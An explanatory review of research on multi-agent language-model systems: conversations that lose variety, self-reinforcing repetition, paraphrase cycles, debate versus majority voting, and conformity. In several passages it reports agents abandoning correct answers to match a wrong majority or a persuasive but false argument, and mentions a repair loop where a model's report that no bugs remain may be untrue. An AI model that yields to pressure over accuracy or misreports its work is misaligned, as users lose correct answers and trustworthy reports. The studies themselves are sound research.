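Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words. Raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of Phi-4 by about 36 and that of GPT-4-mini by about 21, but within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. Transcripts at temperature 2 mix code, several languages and invented words. Any two ten-round stretches of gibberish probably have similar embeddings, so the drop in diversity reflects a loss of meaning more than a narrowing of ideas. Movement was generally greatest at moderate temperatures.

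Raising the limit on each message from 200 to 1,500 tokens made separate runs more alike for most models. Penalizing words during decoding if they made a message resemble those of the last three rounds lowered Llama's within-run diversity from 0.144 to 0.110, although that drop could be due to chance.

One prompt told agents to treat earlier messages as a blacklist and change at least three things about the topic, setting or style. Another required a new historical subject each time, and others gave the agents contrasting personalities or biographies of scholars such as Judea Pearl. A brainstorming prompt assigned an explorer, a critic and a "branch keeper" and told them not to converge, but it lowered within-run diversity for GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. This is probably because it also gave the agents the job of proposing research ideas, and agents that stick to their job stay closer to where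 they began.

Kong and colleagues also tested whether agreeableness or safety training causes the narrowing. They adjusted Llama's internal activity to reduce its preference for agreeing with people, which lowered a sycophancy score by 58%. The adjusted model began its answer to whether 2 + 2 = 4 with "No", but its conversations narrowed as before. The two "uncensored" models narrowed as well. This second result is weak evidence on whether preference training reduces variety, because Kong and colleagues compared the uncensored models with a pool of runs by other models, not with their own original versions. Relaxing a model's refusals also doesn't undo the rest of its preference training.

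Reinforcement learning was the only change that reliably raised cross-run diversity. At each step Qwen 7B wrote six candidate continuations, and the training rewarded those that differed most from the last two rounds, the other agents' current messages and the first three rounds. Within-run diversity rose by 0.403, but when Kong and colleagues measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first, the gain was 0.094 and no longer significant. The text had become nonsense, and cross-run diversity rose because each run repeated different nonsense. One run repeated "next step" in English and Chinese with random words in between, while another filled up with fragments about mathematics.

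Ko and Geiping did not test whether a conversation returns to its region of embedding space after a disturbance. Kong and colleagues came closest to such a test by adding unrelated passages to the prompts every 30 rounds. The conversations moved away and then came back. But the passages never entered the agents' memory, so once they were gone, the agents were again reading mostly their own earlier conversation. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) treats this kind of stability as a working diagnostic, not as proof of a mathematical attractor.

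Some of the 13 attempts may have worked without the tests detecting it, because with three runs per condition even a large improvement can miss significance. AutoGen, a framework with its own rules for choosing the next speaker, roughly doubled Phi-4's within-run diversity, raising it by 0.200, but the p-value was 0.06. The anti-repetition prompt raised GPT-4-mini's within-run diversity by 0.089, an increase of about three quarters over its usual level, but this was not significant after the correction either. The falls in cross-run diversity are also less certain than they look, because they are measured on three pairs of runs, and each run belongs to two pairs, so the measurements are not independent. It is fair to conclude that no single change gave a reliable, coherent improvement across models.

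### How text reinforces itself

Kong and colleagues suspect that the cause is how language models generate text. A model computes the probability of each next token from everything before it, so every message changes the probabilities for later ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of a repeated word rises almost steadily with the number of repetitions. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

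In a conversation, a phrase that one agent happened to use would enter the text that all the agents read, making similar phrases slightly more likely. Each time an agent produced one, the text would contain another example, and the next would become more likely still. Phrases that no agent had used recently would not become more likely in this way.

This narrowing is like drawing from a bag with one red and one blue ball, and returning each ball with another of the same color. After one red draw the probability of red is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4. But separate bags filled this way end up with very different mixtures, whereas the agents' separate runs stayed fairly similar. *Learning to Break the Loop* found that repetition strengthens likely text more than unlikely text, such as a string of random tokens. This may explain the similarity, because the process would then mostly amplify what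 the model already tended to write.

This tendency seems to come from training data, which contains a lot of repetitive text, as *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) points out. Even a small amount may be enough to cause it. In an artificial training task in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), about one training example in a thousand looped. These examples had almost no effect on the model at first, but once it started looping, the probability that it would continue rose towards 1.

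*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tests the effect directly in models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. In both models they tested, more insertions led to more repetitions.

All of these experiments concern repeated words, but Kong and colleagues need to explain repeated meanings. To look for a mechanism, they fed agents' transcripts to Llama 3 8B and recorded its internal activity and predictions. They focused on induction heads, parts of the model that find earlier occurrences of the current token and look up what came next. If "canvas" has usually followed "infinite" in a transcript, these heads make "canvas" more likely when "infinite" appears again.

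In 759 such cases, the usual continuation scored an average of 3.92 logits higher than other continuations from the same transcript, which makes it about 50 times as likely. It was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases. The model favored the usual continuation more strongly in rounds where the heads attended to it more, and this attention grew modestly during the conversation (p = 0.038).

The evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Any good predictor favors a continuation that has been common so far, and "States" tends to follow "United" in varied text too. Kong and colleagues did not switch the heads off to see whether variety returned, and they examined only one small model. They also found that 92% of the common words from the start of a run still appeared at the end of 200 rounds, compared with 17% of the rare ones. Rare words reappear less often in any text, so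 a comparison with human writing is needed to tell whether this is a loss.

A test with a file-compression program is more convincing. When the program already had the preceding transcript, late stretches added less to the compressed size than early ones. The run's own history reduced the compressed size more than the history of another run by the same model, and this advantage grew slightly over time. The agents were therefore increasingly reusing material from their own conversation, in addition to writing in their model's usual style.

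### Paraphrases that go in circles

Models can also repeat themselves without seeing their earlier output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each round was one rewrite by a single model that saw only the latest version.

Most of the models settled into alternating between two versions. GPT-4o mini rewrote a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate as "In this way", with "safeguard" and "dominating", then as "In this manner", with "protection" and "overpowering", and then went back. Wang and colleagues measure this with

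τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after i rounds and d is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. If every version matches the one from two rounds earlier, τ is 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B, which had a weaker cycle, 0.60.

A cycle of two makes sense because the new version has to differ from the last one, and the version before that is already an acceptable paraphrase of it. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the last two versions and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three. Polishing a text, clarifying it, and translating it back and forth produced similar cycles, with τ between 0.83 and 0.87.

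Neither switching at random between four prompts nor alternating between four models broke the cycle. The models seem to share preferences about wording, which is another reason to expect little variety from mixing them. A prompt demanding more varied grammar reduced τ from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after every round reduced τ from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

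Part of the pattern comes from how Wang and colleagues selected the output in each round. The model produced ten candidates and they kept the most probable one, which favors familiar wording. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

In this task the meaning is supposed to stay the same while the wording narrows, which is almost the reverse of what Kong and colleagues describe. The model also isn't given a growing history to copy from. It returns to the same versions because it is biased toward them, whereas the agents in the long conversations can also copy what they have already written.

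*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a similar effect in telephone-game chains, where models rewrite a text one after another and its positivity and difficulty move towards stable levels. But whether a closed loop narrows also depends on what the model has to do in each round. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated paraphrasing made successive texts more alike, while repeated negation with the same model kept changing the text and produced no stable pattern.

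### How much comes from interaction

To test whether agents narrowed because they influenced one another, Kong and colleagues ran a single agent for 200 rounds with the same memory but no partners. Its distance from the start rose early and then slowed, as it did in the groups. Within-run diversity did not differ reliably between one agent and three for any of the four models.

For GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, separate runs with one agent were reliably more alike than separate runs with three. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was reversed but not significant. Adding more agents did not reliably reduce the similarity between runs. Five agents made separate runs of Phi-4 more alike. A test with ten agents covered only 30 rounds because of its cost.

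With so few runs, interaction could still have a moderate effect in either direction. But it can't be necessary for the slowing, since a model talking to itself slows down too. In both cases, the model keeps reading its own output or that of copies of itself. A group may only make the slowing harder to notice, because three agents used a growing range of words while the single agent's vocabulary stayed small.

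The choice of model also affects diversity before any exchange begins. Chen, Tong and colleagues report in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that stronger, highly aligned models bring diminishing gains in diversity in open-ended idea generation.

### From open conversation to debate

These findings are most relevant to systems meant to keep producing new ideas, such as groups of agents that propose research projects. But Kong and colleagues measured the range of what agents wrote, not whether any idea was new or useful. The findings are harder to apply to multi-agent debate, because a debate has a question and usually an answer.

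Staying near the opening subject is often useful in a debate, even though it is a fault in an open-ended conversation. Agents solving a geometry problem should still be discussing that problem in the last round. If they changed the subject, their within-run diversity would rise, but their answer would probably get worse. Similarly, the agents' smaller distances in the AskReddit comparison may partly reflect better attention to the question.

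Outputs can also stop changing because the work is finished. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) has models repair the same program repeatedly until it stops changing or cycles through the same versions. The program can stop changing because the model reports that no bugs remain. Stopping is correct if that report is true, but the lack of further changes doesn't show whether it is. Similarly, low diversity within a debate run can mean that the models have reached the right answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

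The time scales are also very different. A standard debate with two or three rounds would end within the first ten-round stretch, before Kong and colleagues first measure change. Old messages don't accumulate either, because agents see only the previous round's answers.

Self-reinforcement could still affect a short debate, because several agents may give the same answer in a single round. In a debate among ten agents, one agent might read the same answer eight times. If repeating "Answer is A" makes a model more likely to write "A", those eight copies could lead the agent to choose that answer whether or not the reasons for it are good.

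## Why debating agents settle on the majority answer

An agent that reads the same answer eight times may treat each copy as separate, independent evidence. If eight people worked out a sum independently and all got 42, someone who got 41 would have good reason to doubt their own answer. But agents in a debate often run on the same model and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

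### How matching answers add up

*Multi-LLM Debate* builds a theory of debate on this idea. Estornell and Liu assume that a model first infers an underlying concept from everything in its prompt, then writes a response based on that concept. In one of their examples, the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, and the concept is the scene with the letter. Their main assumption is that once a model has inferred a concept, neither the question nor the other agents' responses affect what it writes. A debate can therefore influence an agent only by changing which concept it infers.

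After an agent has read the responses z₁ to zₙ, the weight it gives to a concept θ is

weight(θ) = P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

where x is the question and the probabilities are the agent's own estimates. An agent working alone would use only P(θ) and P(x | θ). The remaining factors come from the debate, and because they multiply, similar responses can quickly outweigh everything else. Suppose an agent alone would favor the right concept over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but each response it reads is twice as likely under the wrong concept. After three such responses the right concept still leads by 10 to 8. After four it trails by 10 to 16, and after ten the odds against it are about 100 to 1.

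Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses an agent reads grows without limit, their shared concept determines what the agent writes next, regardless of the question and the other responses. They also prove that a debate among identical agents becomes static as the number of agents grows. With enough responses to read, all the agents infer the same concept and write from it, so the next round's responses lead them to the same concept again.

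Both results hold even if the concept is wrong. They define a model as having a misconception if a wrong concept seems to explain most questions of some kind better than the right one. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the debate's expected accuracy. Adding different models may not help much if they share the misconception too.

The results about growing numbers of agents describe a limit and don't show how close a group of three or ten comes to it. The assumption about concepts is also strong. A real agent could understand a problem correctly and still copy an arithmetic slip from another agent's solution, but the theory rules this out.

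An experiment by Estornell and Liu supports the main prediction for smaller groups. They showed a model 11 responses to a question, some giving one randomly chosen answer and the rest giving another. The more responses gave the chosen answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Because the choice was random, the effect can't come from majorities usually being right. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strongly current models follow a majority.

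Six copies of one model debating for ten rounds still did better than a single copy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-3.5 improved from 53% to 88% on arithmetic. But the comparison is with a single copy, so it doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a vote among six.

### Why discussion may not raise expected accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the two effects with a simple model of an agent. The agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In each round, the agent reads the previous round's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

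Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads three answers, each with a 0.6 probability of being right.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The agent's belief always changes, but the average change is zero. The expected number of right answers is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the expected new belief is (3 + 1.8)/8 = 0.6.

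The same happens with other numbers. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer and S its total weight, so the weight on the right answer is pS. If it reads N answers and each is right with probability p, it adds an expected Np to that weight and exactly N to the total. The expected new belief is

(pS + Np) / (S + N) = p(S + N) / (S + N) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Here the expected belief stays at 0.6 after any number of rounds. The expected share of red balls in the bag of red and blue balls likewise stays at one half.

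The derivation requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition because they start with the same weights and add the same answers. The condition can fail if agents read only some of the others or have different abilities. Choi and colleagues show that the average belief of a group with different abilities can still be a martingale if all agents read one another and have the same total weight.

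A vote, by contrast, raises accuracy. If three independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.648. In a large group, the vote will almost certainly pick the right answer even if most agents are wrong, as long as the right answer is the most common one. This happens, for example, when 40% of agents choose the right answer and the rest split evenly between two wrong ones.

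Voting after a round of discussion doesn't help in this example. All three agents have read the same answers and share the same new belief, so if those answers were misleading, all three agents were misled. Averaged over the four rows of the table, a vote after one round is right with probability 0.642, slightly lower than for a vote before the discussion.

The model explains why accuracy might not rise, but not why agents end up agreeing. As their weights accumulate, each new answer matters less, and their beliefs can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Agents in the standard debate see only the latest answers, so they may behave more like agents that each copy one of the previous answers at random. Random copying also keeps the expected share of right answers the same, but eventually every agent has the same answer and nothing can change. If two of three agents start out right, the group ends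 up right two times out of three, while an immediate vote would have been right every time. If the agents always adopt the majority answer, the debate gives the same result as the vote. Estornell and Liu's agents are closer to following the majority than to copying at random, because matching responses reinforce one another.

### How well the prediction holds

Choi and colleagues compared debates and votes among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote on the first answers 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding averages were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. On professional medicine questions, however, some Qwen debates reached 81.6%, compared with 79.4% for the vote.

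They also tested the martingale directly by running the next round of the same debate five times. On formal logic questions, the agents' expected accuracy in the next round differed from their current accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The accuracies from whole debates fit the martingale theory less well. The theory predicts that average accuracy should stay about the same throughout a debate. It was flat on most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in round one to 40.5% in round five. The first exchange of answers probably also lowered accuracy on arithmetic. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the questions right, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% in round one, which seems to have been measured after they had read one another's answers.

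Whether debate or voting scores higher can also depend on how a program extracts the final answers. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues first used the extraction method from Du and colleagues, and debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. They then told agents to put their final answer in a fixed format so that the program would miss fewer correct answers. Debate rose to 88.7% and voting to 94.0%. Some of the early evidence that debate beats voting may therefore come from extraction errors.

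### When agents can check an argument

Choi and colleagues' theory treats every answer as a vote without reasoning, but agents in a real debate also read each other's reasoning. If one agent multiplies 17 by 6 and gets 102, an agent that got 112 may check the work and correct itself, while an agent that also got 102 has no reason to change. Right answers then have more influence than wrong ones, so the expected belief is no longer constant.

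In the example above, suppose each right answer adds 2 to the agent's weight and each wrong answer still adds 1. The expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.663 in one round, which is better than the vote. But a wrong answer can also have more influence, for example if its explanation is more convincing. If each wrong answer adds 2 and each right answer adds 1, the expected belief falls to 0.535. Discussion therefore helps if good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones do.

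Choi and colleagues used the answer key to test how much a reliable check could help. Once an agent gave the right answer, the system kept that answer for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. There is no answer key when nobody knows the answer, but a test suite or a proof checker could replace it for some tasks.

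They also tried two changes that don't need the answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76%, but none of the variants they tested reached the 76.9% of an immediate vote. The two changes seem to have helped mainly by preserving the majority that a vote would have found anyway.

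Estornell and Liu instead try to weaken the majority. Between rounds, their system keeps the responses that differ most from one another and those most relevant to the question. A model also lists the errors in a response and rewrites it. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of six GPT-3.5 agents from 74% to 79% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering school and professional subjects. Some of the changes reduced accuracy when used alone. The system selects responses using embeddings, which are less informative for arithmetic because most calculations look alike. Favoring different responses can also weaken a majority that is right.

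### Right answers that become wrong

Wynn and colleagues found agents giving up right answers during debate. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on each group's first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Across three benchmarks, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons and raised it in nine.

The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The largest gain was also on MMLU, where a group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the other differences were a point or two, within the uncertainty of samples of 100 questions.

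Debate helped six of the ten groups on the math benchmark GSM8K and none on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent can check the steps of a math solution, but it would struggle to prove that one of these options is right. This could explain why debate helped more often on GSM8K, although three Llama agents lost accuracy there too.

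Across these debates, agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. This imbalance could occur even if wrong arguments were no more persuasive than right ones, because agents that are usually right have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. For example, if an agent starts out right 80% of the time and changes right and wrong answers at the same rate, it will make four times as many harmful changes as corrections.

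Wynn and colleagues also tried to get agents to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Studies have found that people answer factual questions with less political bias when they are paid for correct answers, so the researchers told each agent that it would receive a payoff for a correct answer and that its goal was to maximize this payoff. The agents gave up correct answers at least as often as they did without this instruction, and in many cases more often.

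### Separating conformity from second thoughts

An agent may also change its answer simply because the system asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048. For 1,040 of these questions, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer:

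- it reconsidered the question alone
- it saw the other agents' answers
- it saw their answers and their reasoning

This produced 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question. Agents changed their answer in 37.0% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the other agents' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. In more than half of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing the others, it also changed its answer when reconsidering alone. Counting every change in a debate as conformity would therefore greatly overstate how often agents conform.

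Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where the agent kept its answer when alone. Some of these switches could be due to chance, because an agent that keeps its answer once may change it on another attempt.

Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

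Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. Of the 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Wrong-to-right changes were also at least as common as right-to-wrong ones in every other combination of model and benchmark that Hao and colleagues tested, but those results were too uncertain to establish a difference.

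The raw counts depend on how many agents start out right and what their peers answer, so Hao and colleagues also compared the rates at which agents adopted right and wrong answers. They adjusted both rates for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents that started out wrong adopted it 33.1% of the time. Agents that started out right adopted a wrong answer 24.4% of the time. Seeing their peers' reasoning as well as their answers raised these rates to 40.4% and 32.1%. Agents were somewhat more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones, but the gap stayed between eight and nine points. The reasoning seems to have made them easier to persuade without making them much better at judging arguments.

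### The size of the majority and the quality of the argument

The main limit on correction was that wrong agents often had no peer with the right answer. This was true of 49.2% of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Only 11.3% of these agents faced a majority of peers who were right.

Hao and colleagues then varied how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single right answer against three wrong ones therefore had little effect, and most of the improvement came when two peers were right and two were wrong. This is close to what Estornell and Liu's theory predicts, and it is a poor outcome for a method that should let one agent correct the others.

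Another experiment shows that an argument can make a wrong answer more persuasive. An agent received a right answer, presented as its own previous answer, and then saw one peer's wrong answer. The peer only stated the answer, asserted that it was correct, added general text that didn't solve the problem, or gave a plausible but wrong argument. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

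| What the peer presented | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text without a solution | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive for all three models. General text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary debates, and the comparison between models isn't quite fair. The arguments were also longer than the other messages, which may account for part of their effect.

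Agents may conform even when they read only a few peers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran three-round debates among ten copies of one model, with each agent reading two, four or nine others. Conformity was already high with two, and it was stronger when the agents' first answers were more varied.

### Does the group gain anything?

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, individual agents became more accurate when they read one another's reasoning. On the questions where they had disagreed, their average accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% when they reconsidered alone, and 45.9% when they read the others' reasoning.

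The group's answer, however, improved no more when agents read one another's reasoning than when they reconsidered alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the first answers and 77.35% of the time after either step. Compared with solo reconsideration, the exchange of reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. If a wrong agent joins a majority that is already right, its own accuracy improves, but the vote doesn't change.

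Bertalanič and Fortuna reached a similar conclusion with smaller models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B) on difficult math and MMLU questions. Agents that debated were no more accurate than agents that corrected themselves in isolation, and they used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave some agents reasoning from unrelated problems, to control for the effect of adding text to the prompt.

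They describe three ways in which these debates fail:

- Agents conform, adopting the most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases.
- Other agents' reasoning unsettles answers that were right, with a rate of up to 70.0%.
- The vote discards right answers that at least one agent has produced, which costs up to 32.3 percentage points compared with always picking such an answer.

These are the highest figures across all their settings, so typical debates may be much better. Voting without debate can also discard right answers. To choose a right answer that only one agent has produced, the system needs some way to recognize it.

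### Making agents more or less agreeable

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the pressure to agree while keeping the debate procedure the same. Their prompts described how agents regarded one another, how much they trusted one another, or how they responded to each other's opinions. Each description had a positive and a negative version. Three different models answered independently and then revised their answers twice.

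The effect was clearest when Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mixtral 8x22B debated MMLU-Pro questions with positive or negative prompts about responding to other agents' opinions. Agents that first disagreed on a question went on to agree unanimously 33.8% of the time with negative prompts and 76.9% with positive ones. But the share of those agreements that were right was lower with positive prompts, at 58.4% compared with 66.9%. Of all the initially disputed questions, the proportion ending in right agreement therefore doubled from about 23% to 45%, and the proportion ending in wrong agreement nearly tripled from 11% to 32%.

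Debates rarely overturned a majority completely. When two of the three agents started with the same wrong answer, all three ended up agreeing on the right one in fewer than 5% of cases, with either kind of prompt. When two agents started with the right answer, all three ended up agreeing on a wrong one even less often. So most of the new wrong agreements must have come from agents joining a majority that was already wrong, or from debates that started with three different answers.

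More agreement didn't always mean lower accuracy. For this group of models, positive prompts gave higher accuracy than negative ones in all six comparisons on factual questions. But across both groups that Shen and colleagues tested, positive prompts gave lower accuracy than no relationship prompt in 10 of 12 comparisons. Prompts that described the relationships as neutral lowered accuracy in all 12, so mentioning relationships at all may cause some of the harm. The effect on agreement was weaker in a group of three GPT models, where positive prompts produced more agreement than negative ones in only one of six comparisons.

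Agreement can also be useful in itself, although it doesn't make an answer to a factual question correct. Shen and colleagues ran a simulation in which agents had to limit their fishing so that the stock could recover. Positive relationships between agents usually led to better results than negative ones, because the agents had to coordinate to succeed.

Telling agents to be more independent can prevent helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt encouraging independence. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by about 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. The same prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points among agents that had started out right and were at high risk of being talked out of it. Resisting the majority is therefore useful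 when an agent is right, but the researchers needed the answer key to identify those agents.

### Agreement without a change of position

Agents can also sound more agreeable without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates between two or three agents on 50 opinion questions about political and social issues. The agents used newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family and Qwen3.8-27B. Before each turn, Qian instructed the agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

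Agents given friendly instructions reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% for agents given hostile ones. Yet in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent's final choice matched its first. The growing agreement that Ko and Geiping measured in their 20-turn debates may therefore partly reflect a friendlier tone.

This doesn't show that newer models resist conformity on factual questions, because opinion questions have no answer key and an agent can't discover that its choice was wrong. Some agents probably also started with the same choice as their partner, especially when both ran on the same model, so they had little reason to change it.

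Qian also examined the probabilities that two open models assigned to their options, looking for changes too small to affect an agent's choice. After another agent disagreed, the probability of a model's current choice hardly changed. But Qwen3.8-27B agreed less strongly with the reasoning behind its choice. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating of its own earlier position fell from complete agreement to mostly agreeing.

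## How reading one another's answers removes variety

When a question has one right answer, a group loses nothing by agreeing on it. But a group searching for a short delivery route or a new research idea needs its agents to try different things, and reading one another's work can stop them from doing so. They can converge on the majority answer. Two agents with no majority to follow can also converge, because each starts to build on what the other has written.

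### Teams of different models

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied this in *The Interaction Tax* using 11 tasks that a program can score, such as packing circles into a square, planning a route through 100 cities and designing a drug-like molecule. They used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released by mid-2025. Every protocol had the same limits on tokens, time and calls to the scoring program. Scores run from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known result.

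The models had different strengths. When each produced eight independent solutions and kept the best, Claude scored 1.000 on circle packing and GPT-4o 0.519. On the Erdős overlap problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself, GPT-4o scored 0.710 and Claude 0.131. Each of the three models scored zero on at least one task where a team of all three did not.

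Ann and colleagues measure what communication adds by subtracting a baseline from the score of communicating agents. The baseline is the score the same agents get when they work independently and the system keeps their best solution. In their version of debate, two agents propose solutions, criticize each other's solutions and then read them in full, and a third agent merges the results. The table gives the average gain or loss over eight tasks.

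| Protocol | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Planner and executors | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Mixture-of-agents | +0.012 | +0.016 |

In the first three protocols, communication helped copies of one model but hurt teams of different models. Ann and colleagues call this loss the interaction tax. They argue that different models begin with different solutions and lose that advantage when they read one another's, whereas copies have less variety to lose. Mixture-of-agents avoids the loss because its proposers never see each other's work.

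Part of the loss arises because three different models working independently usually include one that suits the task, so their discussion has a higher score to beat. This is still the right comparison for someone designing a system, because the mixed team would have scored higher without the discussion.

The averages also depend heavily on single tasks. Debate lost 0.60 on circle packing with different models and 0.52 with copies. Most of the gap between the two columns for debate comes from Difference Bases, a puzzle about choosing numbers whose differences cover every remainder, where copies gained 0.31 and different models lost 0.14. For the chain and the reviewer protocol, nearly all the gap comes from the Erdős problem. Without that task, the reviewer protocol's average gain is close to zero for both kinds of team.

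The benefit of using different models depends on the Erdős problem as well. In a separate experiment with 120 runs on three tasks, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than teams made of copies of one model. When Ann and colleagues left out the Erdős problem, the advantage fell to 0.014, with a confidence interval from −0.109 to +0.139. GPT-4o gave the same constant function in every run of that problem, and the function happened to score well. Mixed teams therefore did well because they included GPT-4o, and three copies of GPT-4o would have found the same function. This supports including a model that suits the task, but it is weak evidence that variety itself helps.

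### What the synthesizer contributes

Synthesis contributes little to the results of mixture-of-agents. On five of seven tasks, the synthesizer copied the best proposal in at least 80% of runs. It improved on the best proposal in 60% of circle packing runs but made it worse in half of the Difference Bases runs. In the 120-run experiment, synthesis scored 0.010 lower than selecting the best proposal, which is well within the margin of error.

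For tasks like these, a program that scores the proposals can therefore replace the synthesizer. No such program exists for essays or research plans, so a person or a model has to choose among the proposals.

No multi-agent protocol beat the best single-agent method on average, although mixture-of-agents came close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The test was demanding because Ann and colleagues chose the best of three single-agent methods separately for each task.

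### How quickly solutions converge

Ann and colleagues report, as a result across protocols, that the mean distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it. But in their detailed figures, both numbers come from mixture-of-agents, before and after synthesis. The proposers in that protocol never interact, so the fall measures how a synthesizer changes a set of proposals. For debate, the mean distance was 0.312, the same as for independent solutions by one model.

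More direct evidence comes from how much the solution changed between rounds. On Difference Bases, change was measured as the share of numbers in two successive solutions that appear in only one of them. In debates between different models, this share was 0.956 between rounds one and two, when the agents had exchanged only criticism, and 0.479 between rounds two and three, after they had read each other's full solutions. In debates between copies, it fell only from 0.950 to 0.891. On the molecule task, the change fell from 0.669 to 0.378 with different models and from 0.571 to 0.412 with copies.

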